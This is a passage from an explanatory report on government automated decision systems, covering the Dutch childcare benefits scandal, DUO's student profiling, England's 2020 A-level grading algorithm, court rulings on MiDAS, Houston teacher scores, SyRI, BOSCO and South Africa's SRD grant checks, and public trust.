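The authority also had a financial motive. Amnesty reports that it had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of its new methods, which encouraged staff to demand repayment whether or not an accusation was true. Martijn van der Steen, a professor of public administration who helped to train the benefits staff, is more sympathetic to them in Erasmus Magazine's *The benefits affair is also the consequence of a societal trend* (2021). He says most of them wanted to help the public and were dismayed by the result. He blames both the procedures, which divided parents into fraudsters and those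 who had given correct information, and the MPs and members of the public who had demanded zero tolerance.

Political pressure may explain how the harsh policy began, but it hardly excuses how long it lasted, because officials were warned in 2017. That year the national ombudsman criticised the disproportionate treatment of 232 families in the CAF 11 case, and the tax authority's chief legal adviser warned of serious problems in the benefit system in an internal memo. Parliament did not receive the full memo until December 2020.

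Also in 2017, the tax authority told the data protection authority that it held no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities and did not use nationality to choose whom to check. The head of the benefits division admitted in 2019 that this statement was wrong or incomplete. In January 2020 the benefits system still held the second nationalities of 110,000 Dutch citizens, although the tax authority should have deleted such data six years earlier. The trade publication Computable reports that the data protection authority fined the finance minister, who was responsible for the tax authority, €2.75 million.

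### Checks on parents of foreign descent

In September 2022 the Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) published the best evidence on whom these practices affected most. Its summary, *Hadden de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen discriminerende effecten?*, covers everyone who received childcare benefit in 2014 or 2018. For each check or label, the figures below give the rate among people of foreign descent divided by the rate among people of Dutch descent.

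| Check or label | How the tax authority selected people | 2014 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk classification model | Score, with Dutch nationality as one indicator | 8.39 | 5.74 |
| "High benefit, high risk" rule | Automatic selection of large awards | 5.60 | 3.52 |
| Checks before the final award | Missing or unverified information | 1.60 | 1.19 |
| CAF investigations | Tips about organisations | 16.10 | Ended that year |
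| Intent or gross negligence | Officials' decisions and a default threshold | 6.99 | 5.08 |
| FSV blacklist (sample only) | Suspicions entered by officials | 5.25 | 3.90 |

In 2014, parents of foreign descent were about twice as likely overall to face a check. The gaps were much larger in checks for fraud, and widest in the CAF investigations, which officials chose without the model.

The rule for large awards did not use nationality, yet it selected people of foreign descent 5.6 times as often. A likely reason is that poorer families get larger benefits, and families of foreign descent are more often poor. Deleting nationality from the model might therefore have left much of the gap. The model also counted anyone with a Dutch passport as Dutch, whatever their descent, so the nationality indicator cannot have caused the whole difference.

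These ratios do not adjust for income, hours of care or how often each group made mistakes, so they don't show how much of each gap the authority could have justified. The institute needed only to decide whether the gaps were large or persistent enough to create a presumption of indirect discrimination, and it found that they were. Parents had spent years trying to prove their innocence, but in NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often*, the institute's chair, Jacobine Geel, explains that because of this finding, those who complain to the institute need no further proof, and the tax authority must show in each case that it did not discriminate.

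### Resignation, inquiries and compensation

On 17 December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"). It concluded that the tax authority had breached basic principles of the rule of law, and that lawmakers and judges shared the blame. Prime Minister Mark Rutte apologised on 15 January 2021, and his government resigned the same day. In a letter to parliament, a later Dutch government (2024) recalled that Rutte's cabinet had called the affair a black page in the history of the Dutch state. Van der Steen pointed out that governments fall more easily near the end of their term, and an election was only two months away, but he thought the ministers were sincere.

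A second, broader inquiry reported on 26 February 2024 that the cabinet, parliament, government agencies and courts had all failed, and that the press had whipped up anger about fraud. According to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives*, the commission warned that the same thing could happen again at any moment because the underlying patterns were still there. Its chair, Michiel van Nispen, said that a government that does not see people loses trust.

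That article reports that the tax authority gave 11,000 people extra scrutiny because they had dual nationality. The risk model did not use dual nationality, so this harm must have come from other checks. The article also reports that social workers removed more than 1,600 children from families caught up in the scandal. Debt may well have contributed, but the figure does not show how many of those children would have stayed at home without it.

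The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused. Ministers first expected several thousand such parents, while Erasmus Magazine estimated 26,000 in February 2021. By later that year, 42,000 people had come forward, according to Amnesty, and the government eventually compensated 44,000.

In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 parents had been wrongly compensated as victims. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises NRC's findings, which are based on seven closely involved sources and on internal emails and memos. At €30,000 each, those payments total at least €600 million.

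The dispute is about one criterion, under which the government accepted parents as victims if the tax authority had stopped their benefit without first sending a letter that gave them a chance to respond. Officials warned from the start that the authority's records showed it had sent many of these letters. Ministers assumed the records were incomplete, and the officials who ran the compensation scheme were not allowed to use them. Early in 2026, government auditors concluded that the records were accurate.

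The ministry did not explicitly deny the report, but said that nobody could know how many payments were wrong without reassessing every file. It had decided to believe parents who said they had received no letter. This was understandable after years of officials disbelieving parents, and a wrong payment does far less harm than a wrong accusation. But officials had good reason to doubt this blanket assumption, and ministers again ignored their warnings. A wrong payment also does not mean that the parent lied, since many may have forgotten the letter or applied in good faith.

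### DUO's three criteria

The Dutch education agency, DUO, got a similar result from a much simpler system. Students who live away from their parents receive a larger grant, so a student can gain by registering at a false address. From 2012 to 2023, DUO scored students' risk of fraud using their type of education, their age and the distance between their address and their parents'. Vocational students automatically got a higher score than students in higher education. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) reports that the developers relied on "experiences" and "common sense", and that DUO never evaluated the profile.

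Caseworkers then used their own criteria to decide whom to investigate, such as whether a student lived alone and how much floor space each resident had. Investigators visited homes unannounced and made inquiries in the neighbourhood. A change in the law had lowered DUO's standard of proof, and DUO could reclaim the extra grant and impose a fine. As with childcare benefits, the profile affected who was likely to be investigated, and the law made it easier for an investigation to end in a wrong accusation.

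The profile did not use nationality or ethnicity, but research for the education minister found that all three of its criteria correlated with ethnic background, so students with a non-European migration background were more likely to get a high score. DUO also selected these students for home visits disproportionately often. DUO staff and lawyers for students had raised concerns about bias, but DUO did not properly investigate them. It kept using the profile for three years after a Dutch court struck down SyRI, another government fraud detection system, in February 2020.

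The minister suspended the profile in June 2023, after journalists reported on it, and the government apologised for indirect discrimination in March 2024. That October a district court annulled a decision against one student because DUO had used a discriminatory profile to select the student. In November the minister announced that DUO would reverse every decision based on the profile and return the money, presumably even to students who had claimed a grant they weren't entitled to.

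Amnesty International argues that DUO also discriminated by social class because it treated vocational students as more suspect. The government has not accepted this. Amnesty also thinks it is unclear whether such a simple profile would count as AI under the European Union's AI Act. When the government apologised, it announced plans to redesign the profile and bring back risk-based checks, but a State Commission has since called on it to stop profiling.

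## Why did England withdraw its 2020 exam grading algorithm?

In August 2020, England gave about 275,000 pupils exam grades that depended heavily on how earlier pupils at their school had done. It withdrew the grades four days later. Ofqual, the exams regulator, had consulted the public, tested its method and looked for bias before using it, unlike DUO.

The grades were for A-levels, the exams that most pupils take at 18, usually in three subjects. Grades run from A* down to E, with U for a fail, and universities rely on them to choose students.

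### Why not use the teachers' grades?

On 18 March 2020, the education secretary cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. Two weeks later he directed Ofqual to make sure, as far as possible, that grades followed "a similar profile to that in previous years". Ofqual asked teachers to estimate the grade each pupil would most likely have got and to rank the pupils in each subject.

The teachers' grades were much higher than any previous results. According to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), they would have put 37.7% of entries at A or above, compared with 25.2% in 2019. The Education Policy Institute (2020) pointed to a similar jump in France, where the pass rate for the baccalauréat rose from 78% to 92% that year.

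Teachers could produce this result honestly. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how a pupil would do on a good day. Even a teacher who followed the instructions exactly could end up with too many high grades. Suppose ten pupils each have a 70% chance of a B and a 30% chance of a C. A B is the most likely grade for each pupil, so the teacher predicts ten Bs, but in a real exam about three would get a C.

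Teachers are better at ranking pupils than at predicting their exact grades. In the studies Ofqual reviewed, about half of teachers' predictions were exactly right, but the correlation between predicted and actual grades was fairly high, at 0.76 to 0.85. A teacher who predicts one grade too high for every pupil still ranks them correctly. So Ofqual decided to keep the rankings and, in most classes, replace the teachers' grades.

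### From a school's past to a pupil's grade

Ofqual tested eleven methods and chose the Direct Centre Performance model (a "centre" is a school or college). For each A-level subject, the exam boards worked out what share of a school's pupils had got each grade or better over the previous three years.

They then adjusted those shares for the ability of this year's class, using GCSEs, the exams pupils take at 16. National figures showed how pupils with given GCSE results usually did at A-level. The boards used them to predict results for this year's class and for the school's earlier classes, and added the difference:

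P = c + r(q − p)

Here *c* is the share of the school's past pupils who got a certain grade or better, *q* is the national prediction for this year's class, and *p* is the prediction for the earlier classes. *r* is the share of pupils whose GCSE results the boards could trace, so the adjustment was smaller where they had little data. In Ofqual's example, 74.2% of past pupils got a C or better, the two predictions were 68.1% and 62.6%, and *r* was 0.89. The expected share for this year was therefore 74.2 + 0.89 × (68.1 − 62.6), or 79.1%.

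The boards then went down the teacher's ranking and gave out grades to match these shares as closely as possible. In Ofqual's example class of 35 pupils, the one ranked last got a U at this stage. Finally, the boards adjusted the grade boundaries nationally.

Suppose a class of 20 has the same GCSE results as earlier classes, so no GCSE adjustment is needed. If the school's past grades in the subject are 5% A*, 20% A, 35% B, 30% C and 10% D, the method gives the class one A*, four As, seven Bs, six Cs and two Ds. The teacher's grades below are invented, but they are generous in roughly the way the real ones were.

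| Rank in class | Teacher's grade | Model's grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A* | A* |
| 2 | A* | A |
| 3–5 | A | A |
| 6–8 | A | B |
| 9–12 | B | B |
| 13–15 | B | C |
| 16–18 | C | C |
| 19–20 | C | D |

Nine of the 20 pupils get a lower grade than their teacher gave them. The two ranked lowest get a D whatever their work was like. One of them could avoid it only if the teacher had ranked her above a classmate, who would then get the D instead. The grades would be the same even if the whole class had worked much harder since their GCSEs than earlier classes did.

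The GCSE adjustment gave exceptional pupils at weak schools only limited help. Suppose nobody at a school has got above a B in three years, and its pupils' GCSEs are usually near the national middle. This year one girl, whom her teacher ranks first, has GCSEs in the top tenth. In Ofqual's example figures, 36% of such pupils get an A* and another 43% get an A. Her presence raises the class's expected number of A*s by about 0.36, and its expected number of grades at A or above by 0.72. The boards could award only whole grades, so she would get an A but could not get an A*. If her GCSEs were in the second tenth instead, she would get a B, although pupils like her most often get an A.

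### Small classes

Ofqual relied on teachers' grades for very small classes because the results of a few past pupils are a poor guide to those of the next few. It measured class size by the harmonic mean of the 2020 entry and the total entry for the earlier years, an average that leans towards the smaller number. Pupils got their teacher's grades if this size was below 5 and the model's grades if it was above 15. In between, the exam boards mixed the two. For example, a school with 8 pupils in 2020 and 24 over the previous three years had a size of 12, so the teacher's grades counted for 30%.

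Ofqual knew that using teachers' grades for small classes would favour those classes, because the grades were generous. It considered lowering grades in larger classes to keep the national total steady, but decided against it because those pupils would have lost marks only to offset the generous grades given to others. The effect varied widely by subject. In Latin, where 72% of schools had a very small entry, the share of grades at A or above was nearly 20 percentage points higher than the national prediction, compared with half a point in psychology.

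### How accurate was the model?

Because the 2020 exams were cancelled, Ofqual tested the model by using it to predict 2019 grades. It predicted the exact grade in 68% of cases in history, 61% in mathematics, 50% in French and 27% in Italian. However, the test left out the small-class rule, which would have replaced many of the Italian predictions.

Ofqual emphasised a looser measure. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, leaving out schools with fewer than ten entries, the model came within one grade for more than 90% of pupils. This is less impressive than it sounds because most grades are close together in the middle of the scale. In 2019, giving every entry a B would have been within one grade 68% of the time. An error of one grade can also lose a pupil a university place.

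Ofqual also compared the model with ordinary marking, in which a second examiner would often have given a different grade, and found the two about equally accurate. The comparison was biased in the model's favour because it ranked pupils by their actual 2019 marks, whereas in 2020 the exam boards had only teachers' rankings, made during a lockdown. Ofqual acknowledged that its figures assumed the rankings were correct.

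A more sophisticated formula would not have solved the problem. Several of the eleven methods were complex regression models, and the best of these came within about two percentage points of the chosen method in the four A-level subjects Ofqual compared. All eleven lacked any work by the pupil that examiners had marked to a common standard.

### Four days in August

Schools gave out the A-level grades on 13 August. The model had lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades, about 281,000, and raised 2.2%. About 25,000 fell by two grades or more. The Guardian (2020) had forecast the 39% figure a week earlier. Overall results were more generous than the year before, with 27.6% of grades at A or above, but this did little to reassure pupils whose own grades had been lowered.

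The differences between types of school made the anger worse:

| Type of school | A or above, 2019 | A or above, 2020 model | Rise in points | Rise as a proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (private) | 43.9% | 48.6% | 4.7 | 11% |
| Comprehensive | 19.8% | 21.8% | 2.0 | 10% |
| Academy | 23.6% | 25.3% | 1.7 | 7% |
| Selective state | 36.0% | 37.2% | 1.2 | 3% |
| Sixth-form and further education college | 20.5% | 20.8% | 0.3 | 1% |

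The small-class rule is a likely cause of the gap. *Ofqual missed A-level private school bonus* (2020), in the education magazine Tes, cites the statisticians Philip Nye and Dave Thompson, who pointed out that private schools are more likely to have small classes. Channel 4 News (2020) was more cautious, concluding that the public data could not show how much of the gap came from Ofqual's method.

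Carl Cullinane, a researcher at the social mobility charity the Sutton Trust, called the figures "eyebrow-raising" in Tes' *A levels 2020* (2020). He also suggested that private schools' higher starting rate of As might explain some of the rise. The last column of the table supports him, because private schools' proportional gain was barely larger than that of comprehensives. Colleges lost out more clearly because they teach large classes and therefore got the full effect of the model.

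Pupils protested in London and other cities, some chanting against the algorithm. Ministers were already in a weak position because Scotland had abandoned a similar adjustment two days before England's results came out. England did the same on 17 August, according to a notice on Ofqual's *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020). Pupils received the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's, and the same rule applied to the GCSE results due that week. Ofqual's chief regulator, Sally Collier, left her post on 25 August.

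### Ofqual's defence

Ofqual's strongest argument was about fairness between schools. Teachers had no common training in grading, and some schools were bound to be more generous than others. A pupil with a strict teacher would then lose a university place to an equally good pupil with a lenient one. Correcting only for national grade inflation would not have fixed this. Ofqual also argued that generally high grades would be unfair to the 2019 and 2021 school leavers, who would compete with the 2020 group for places and jobs.

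Ofqual had also consulted on the principles, and its first consultation drew more than 12,500 responses. In a later one, 89% of respondents supported its aims for the adjustment, but only 54% agreed with giving statistics more weight than teachers' grades. After the consultation, Ofqual made clear that making the method easy to explain was a lower priority than its other aims. It published the full technical account on results day, too late for outsiders to test the method before pupils got their grades.

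Critics mainly complained that the model judged pupils by their school's history. Ofqual replied that the model was unbiased, which was largely true in the sense Ofqual meant. It had compared schools with different shares of poor pupils, girls, ethnic minorities and other groups, and found that the model's errors were mostly unrelated to these differences. Ofqual aimed only to avoid widening existing gaps between groups, not to reduce them.

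But a method can be accurate for a school on average and still misjudge individual students. The best evidence for the complaint comes from Ofqual's own test of the model on GCSE English, in which schools' results varied less from year to year than they had in reality. Ofqual took this as reassurance that the model would not make gaps worse. It also means that a class having an unusually good year would get the grades of a more ordinary one.

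Ofqual considered giving higher grades to schools whose results were improving, but rejected the idea because very few schools improve steadily. In one analysis of GCSE results, only 0.8% had beaten the national average change two years in a row. This was a good reason not to predict improvement, but it meant that pupils at schools that had improved received no adjustment to their grades.

Ofqual offered disappointed pupils an exam in the autumn, but those who took it would usually have missed the start of the university year.

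### Who gained from the teachers' grades?

Under the new rule, at least 37.7% of A-level grades would be A or above. This was the share that teachers had awarded, about one and a half times the 2019 share. According to TeachingTimes' *An Evaluation of Centre Assessment Grades From Summer 2020* (2021), two-thirds of A-level students had at least one result raised, and teachers' grades were on average about half a grade higher than results in earlier years.

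Private schools kept their advantage after the reversal. Their share of A* grades still rose by nearly twice as much as the state sector's (Tes, 2020). *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* (Stratton, Zanin and Noden, 2021) found that pupils in independent schools, in small classes and in deprived areas gained slightly more than others, and those in sixth-form centres gained less. Most of the usual relationships between grades and pupils' backgrounds barely changed, so favouritism in the teachers' grades was not as widespread as some people had feared.

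Pupils whose schools had graded carefully probably fared worst. In May, Ofqual had told schools how many years of past results it would use, partly to help teachers who wanted to keep their grades in line with those results. Schools that did so gave their pupils realistic grades, but after 17 August nobody corrected the grades of more generous schools. Ofqual had warned of this unfairness, which was much less visible than a lowered grade because no pupil could identify the mark they had lost by having a stricter teacher.

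### Could any model have held results steady?

A model could easily have kept national results the same as in 2019 by lowering enough grades, but the number needed was large. Teachers' grades in 2020 were above the 2019 results by a total of about 52 grades for every 100 entries. To return to the 2019 pattern, even a better model would have had to lower about half of all grades by one, or fewer grades by more than one. Ofqual lowered 39% of grades because it allowed some inflation, especially in small classes.

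The regulator therefore had to choose whose grades to lower. Taking the same amount off every school's grades would have been unfair to schools that had graded carefully. Basing grades on pupils' own GCSE results would have held back anyone who had improved since taking those exams at 16. Practice exam results were hard to compare because schools set and marked the exams differently. Each method could have produced the right totals while giving many pupils the wrong grade, with no way to tell which pupils.

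Holding national results steady can be reasonable. In an ordinary year, exam boards use statistics to set grade boundaries so that results don't jump because of an easy paper, but each pupil's grade then depends on their own exam marks. In 2020 the government kept the national target but cancelled the exams that normally make it fair.

With a looser target, the exam boards could have accepted teachers' grades unless a school's were far above its record, and then asked that school for pupils' work. This would have caused some grade inflation, and checking thousands of schools in a few weeks would have been difficult. Ofqual rejected giving teachers' grades more weight because of the inflation. Yet it also wrote that giving many pupils too low a grade would do far more harm than giving them too high a one, since grades that summer were meant to let people move on to the next stage of their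 lives. The minister's direction favoured limiting inflation, but its words "as far as is possible" left Ofqual some room, only part of which it used.

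## Why have courts struck down or limited automated public decisions?

England withdrew its 2020 grades before any court could rule on them. Other governments kept using their systems until people sued, as Australians did over Robodebt. Judges then had to decide whether the government had acted lawfully, and they have often ruled that it had not. They have seldom decided whether its formula gave the right answers.

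### Michigan's fraud findings

MiDAS accused tens of thousands of unemployed people of fraud, and lawsuits revealed much of how it worked. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, employers reported each worker's pay every quarter, and if they did not break the total down by week, MiDAS spread it evenly over 13 weeks. Robodebt later did the same with a year's earnings. A man who lost his job partway through a quarter and then claimed benefits would therefore appear to have hidden earnings.

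The system then sent him a questionnaire asking whether he had intentionally given false information and why he believed he was entitled to benefits. If he chose "I needed the money" as his reason, the program's rules treated him as a fraudster even if he had denied giving false information. They also treated him as a fraudster if he failed to reply within 10 days online or 14 days on paper. Many people never saw the questionnaire. MiDAS looked back six years and wrote to old addresses, and claimants who had gone paperless got an email that did not mention fraud.

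Patti Jo Cahoo, for whom the federal case is named, got a bill for $7,095 in benefits and a 400% penalty of $28,380. The state's consultants had recommended automation partly because staff were "reluctant to render a determination of fraud", which the staff thought too harsh on claimants.

Gilman and others write that MiDAS made its accusations without any human involvement, but the court record is less clear. Staff could carry out every stage except generating the questionnaire, and the claimants dropped their original allegation that people hardly ever took part. The agency estimated that only about 14.8% of the fraud findings might have been fully automatic. Staff involvement probably made little difference to the people accused, because staff applied the same decision rules as the program.

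The well-known 93% error rate can't describe all of the state's cases. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, takes it from a January 2017 newspaper report, published before the state had finished reviewing them. The claimants' lawyers counted about 67,000 people with fraud findings. If about 40,000 of those findings were wrong, the overall error rate was nearer 60%.

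Claimants sued in April 2015, and the agency switched off automatic fraud findings that August. In November the US Department of Labor found that Michigan had broken federal law, partly because it inferred dishonest intent without having staff assess it. Under a 2017 settlement, the agency reviewed its fraud findings from those two years and overturned every one that was based only on a claimant's failure to respond.

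The state still resisted paying compensation, arguing that the law already let claimants appeal. Grant Bauserman had done so, protesting a demand for $19,910 on time, but the agency took his tax refund anyway and admitted its mistake more than three months later. Four of the Michigan Supreme Court's seven judges held in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that people can claim damages from the state if it violates their right to *due process*, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure before the government takes someone's property. Two of the dissenters objected that only the legislature may create such a claim.

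The court did not decide whether MiDAS was accurate or had violated anyone's rights, because there had been no trial. The state then settled for $20 million, and a judge approved the settlement in January 2024, nearly nine years after the first lawsuit. About 3,000 claimants shared the money, an average of roughly $6,700 each before any costs.

### Home care in Arkansas and Idaho

Arkansas pays for carers who help disabled people wash, eat and get out of bed. Until 2016, a nurse visited each person and used her judgment to set their hours of care. After that, nurses still interviewed each person, but software used the answers to place them in one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours, and the nurse could not change the result. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours of care a week to 32.

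In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, in 2017, the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld an order blocking the formula because the state's public notice had not properly told people about the change, so they could not comment on it. The state had argued that the formula was more objective than nurses, who might treat similar people differently, but the court did not consider whether this was true. A lower court struck down the rule in 2018, and the state brought in a different assessment in 2019.

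The lawsuits also uncovered mistakes that did not affect the ruling. The software handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, so hundreds of people received the wrong number of hours, usually too few. Nobody could have found this error from a single letter announcing a cut.

Idaho used a formula to set yearly budgets for the care of adults with developmental disabilities. An assessor recorded what each person could do, and the formula used past spending on similar people to estimate what their care should cost. When many budgets fell, the state claimed that the calculation, which turned out to be a spreadsheet, was a trade secret and refused to explain it.

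*K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016) is the clearest case in which a judge examined the statistics. Federal judge Lynn Winmill found that the state had thrown out about two-thirds of its past records as incomplete or implausible and built its budget formula on the rest. He held that the formula produced arbitrary results and therefore violated due process. He did not forbid budget formulas, and under a later settlement the state agreed to develop a better one.

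### Houston's teacher scores

A *value-added score* is an estimate of how much a teacher has improved pupils' test results. Houston's school district bought its scores from SAS, a software company, and in 2012 aimed to dismiss 85% of the teachers they rated ineffective. In simplified form, the calculation is:

index = (average growth of the teacher's pupils − average growth across the state) / standard error

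The standard error measures how far the result might be off by chance, and it shrinks as the number of pupils grows. An index above 2 rated a teacher well above average, and one below −2 rated them well below. The software reported no detectable difference for an index between −1 and 1. Suppose a teacher's 25 pupils grow by two points less than the state average, with a standard error of 1.6. The index is −1.25, which is below average. A colleague with the same shortfall but 100 pupils might have a standard error of 0.8 and an index of −2.5, which is well below average.

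Teachers can fall below these cut-offs by chance. If the errors follow a bell curve, about one in six teachers who are exactly average will get an index below −1.

The teachers' union sued, and federal judge Stephen Smith ruled on the main arguments in May 2017. He rejected the claim that the scores were too inaccurate to be a rational basis for judging teachers, because the constitutional test of rationality lets governments use blunt tools. But he let the claim about fair procedure go to trial. SAS kept its code and methods secret, the teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores, and the district did not check them. A teacher could therefore lose her job because of a typing mistake or software fault that nobody noticed.

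The district would not correct mistakes in individual scores either. Each score depended on everyone else's, so changing one meant paying to recalculate them all, which might alter other teachers' ratings. The judge accepted that SAS could keep its trade secrets, but not that the district could use them to dismiss people. The district settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

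### Secret models in the Netherlands and Spain

SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting benefit and tax fraud, combined government records on subjects such as work, housing, debts, education and fines. Software compared the records with a risk model, and analysts turned the matches into reports on people who might deserve investigation. Cities used it on particular neighbourhoods, mostly poor ones.

Civil rights groups and a trade union challenged the law behind SyRI, so they didn't have to show that the system had wrongly accused a particular person. The state argued that publishing the model would help fraudsters avoid detection, and that a SyRI report only started an inquiry. In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague agreed that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the government could use new technology for it. But it found that the law let officials combine so much personal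 data, with so little transparency, that it violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights.

People did not automatically learn that SyRI had produced a report on them, and even the judges could not see the model. The court said SyRI might discriminate against poor people and immigrants, but did not find that it had. The state did not appeal. In 2024, however, parliament passed an inter-agency data-sharing law that critics nicknamed "Super SyRI".

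Spain's Supreme Court went further against secrecy in September 2025, when it ordered the government to give Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, access to the source code of BOSCO. This program checks whether people qualify for a discount on their electricity bills, using fixed rules and no prediction. Civio believed that BOSCO was rejecting people who qualified, including some widowed pensioners, and asked for the code in 2018. The government refused, citing intellectual property and security, and the lower courts agreed. The Supreme Court did not decide whether BOSCO made mistakes, but outsiders can now look for them.

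### South Africa's bank checks

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about $23, to working-age adults with little or no income. The government introduced it in May 2020 during the pandemic, and about 8 million people receive it. The social security agency, SASSA, checks applicants automatically every month. It refuses the grant if more than R624 has entered someone's bank account. It also looks for applicants in government databases, such as the tax register and the lists of people receiving unemployment insurance or student aid.

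The bank check doesn't take into account why the money arrived. Suppose a woman receives R700 for her brother, who has no account. The check counts it as her income, and she loses the grant. Under the rules she could appeal, but could not submit evidence that was missing from her application. Robodebt made people prove that they owed nothing, but these rules stopped her from submitting new evidence to prove that the money was her brother's.

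The North Gauteng High Court's *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025) cites a 2021 report by a university research unit and a National Treasury team, which estimated that the checks wrongly rejected 4.5 million of the 13 million people who qualified, or 35%. The estimate is based on how often people change jobs and the age of the unemployment data, which was one to two years out of date, so it is not a count of actual mistakes. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal as state challenges* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the claimants now put the database error rate at 33% and say that 99% of appeals fail. The appeal failure rate shows little about whether the first decisions were right, because the rules kept out evidence that might have corrected them.

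Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social* (2026), an article by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, blames the digital process for a fall from 16 million recipients to 5.6 million. Some of the fall must have another cause, because the government also lowered the income limit from R595 to R350 in April 2022, when approvals dropped from 10.9 million to 5.6 million in a month. It raised the limit to R624 later that year, after another lawsuit.

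Judge Leonard Twala ruled against the government on 23 January 2025. He agreed that the government needed safeguards against fraud, especially for a grant of this size. But both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable, and he thought it absurd to make poor applicants responsible for keeping them up to date. SASSA's own reports had called the bank check a blunt instrument. The government estimated that 18.3 million people had too little to live on, yet budgeted for 10.5 million. Twala concluded that the government was using the checks to limit the number of recipients and save money, which was unreasonable and violated the constitutional rights to equality and social assistance.

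The judge struck down both automated checks, the rule that people could apply only online, and the ban on new evidence in appeals, which the government had already conceded was too strict. But he upheld two questions on the form about how applicants support themselves. He also ruled that only regular income counts, and ordered the government to plan increases in the grant, though he left the amounts to ministers.

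The order against the bank check is quite sweeping. The claimants had proposed a narrower alternative, in which SASSA would disregard the results until it fixed specific faults, such as counting the same money twice within a household. The Treasury had warned that without any bank check the grant would in effect go to everyone. That is probably an exaggeration, but repairing the check would have met much of the objection to it while keeping a safeguard.

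The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. *South Africa: Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the government's lawyers said no system was perfect and that handling some 15 million people by hand would cause "administrative paralysis". They also said the changes would cost between R93 billion and R139 billion a year. But that range depends on how far the grant and the income limit rise, so it shows little about the cost of more accurate checks. The judges asked why SASSA's offices could not help people who had no phone.

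The court had not ruled by 25 November, according to Damons's *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (2026). The government has extended the SRD grant until March 2028. It has delayed the replacement policy because the Treasury insisted on waiting for the judgment.

### Cases that governments won

Officials also won a ruling in the MiDAS litigation. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let claimants sue officials personally over allegations that the state had cut off benefits without warning or a hearing. But the trial judge then refused to let about 67,000 people sue as a group because they had run into different faults at different stages, which left only a handful of individual claims.

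In the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), two supervisors won immunity from the remaining claims. Evidence showed that the claimants had stopped receiving benefits before the accusations, and that the state had sent them notices and offered several levels of appeal before it took any money. Officials are personally liable only if they break clearly established law, and the court found no earlier case close enough to this one. One of the three judges dissented in part. The court expressly left open whether MiDAS's questionnaires and notices were lawful.

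Courts may allow the use of a secret score if an official can depart from it. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS in sentencing, although the maker would not reveal how the tool weighed its inputs. The defendant, Eric Loomis, could check the information that went into his score, and the score was only one of several factors in his sentence. The court required written warnings about the tool's limits and said that the score must not determine the sentence. Houston's teachers fared better in court partly because the district had tied dismissals closely to their scores.

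Courts have rarely ruled against a government solely because its decision tool was inaccurate. Florida judged some teachers by the test results of pupils they did not teach. A federal appeals court upheld this in 2015 because officials could rationally believe it would encourage the whole school to improve.

### What the rulings required

Courts have relied on five main grounds. The table shows what a government would have to change to satisfy each one, and whether the change would also improve decisions.

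| Legal ground | Main cases | What would satisfy a court | Would decisions become more accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lawful authority | Arkansas, Robodebt | A properly adopted rule or a new law | Not necessarily |
| No notice or reasons | MiDAS | A clear accusation and time to answer it | Yes, for people who reply |
| No way to check the calculation | Houston, SyRI, BOSCO | Access to the code, data or method | Only if someone finds and fixes the errors |
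| Irrational or arbitrary criteria | Idaho, South Africa | Better data or different criteria | Usually |
| Disproportionate intrusion into privacy | SyRI | Less data and stronger safeguards | Not necessarily |

Only the fourth ground directly concerns the quality of the formula, and even there judges seldom measure it. Twala relied on the parties' agreement that the databases were unreliable and did not calculate an error rate. The case of Sheri Lederman, a teacher in New York State, is a rare exception. Her score for her pupils' progress fell from 14 out of 20 to 1 in a year, although their results were similar. In 2016 a judge heard evidence from statisticians and annulled the score as arbitrary, but the ruling covered only her.

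Courts have good reasons to rule on procedure rather than on the formula itself. Judges are not statisticians, and choosing the best formula would be making policy, which is a job for elected governments. Judges also often lack evidence because the agency has kept the model secret or never tested it. A lawsuit over procedure can still expose errors, as one did in Arkansas.

Gilman argues that due process was designed to restrain human officials and cannot control automated systems by itself. A hearing settles one person's case, while the same error may affect thousands, and compensation arrives years after the harm. Her criticism fits MiDAS well but the Dutch and South African cases less so, because those courts let organisations challenge the rules for everyone at once.

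A government can also comply with a ruling on procedure and still use a poor formula. Even if Houston had published its code, data and every step of the calculation, about one in six exactly average teachers would still have scored below average by chance.

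## Do failed systems reduce public trust?

Inquiries and campaigners often say that failed systems reduce public trust in government, but a drop is hard to find in national surveys. Trust fell in the Netherlands around the time of the childcare scandal, when much else was going wrong, and it rose in Australia after Robodebt. Experiments give clearer results. People who read about a government algorithm making mistakes expect other algorithms to make them too, and some say they would be less likely to apply for help.

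### Dutch trust during the pandemic

According to *A longitudinal study of decreased trust during the corona pandemic*, 69% of the Dutch population trusted the government at the start of the coronavirus pandemic, and trust then declined strongly in 2020 and 2021. The cabinet's resignation and the parliamentary report on the childcare scandal came in the middle of that decline, so they may have contributed to it, but the timing alone doesn't show that they did.

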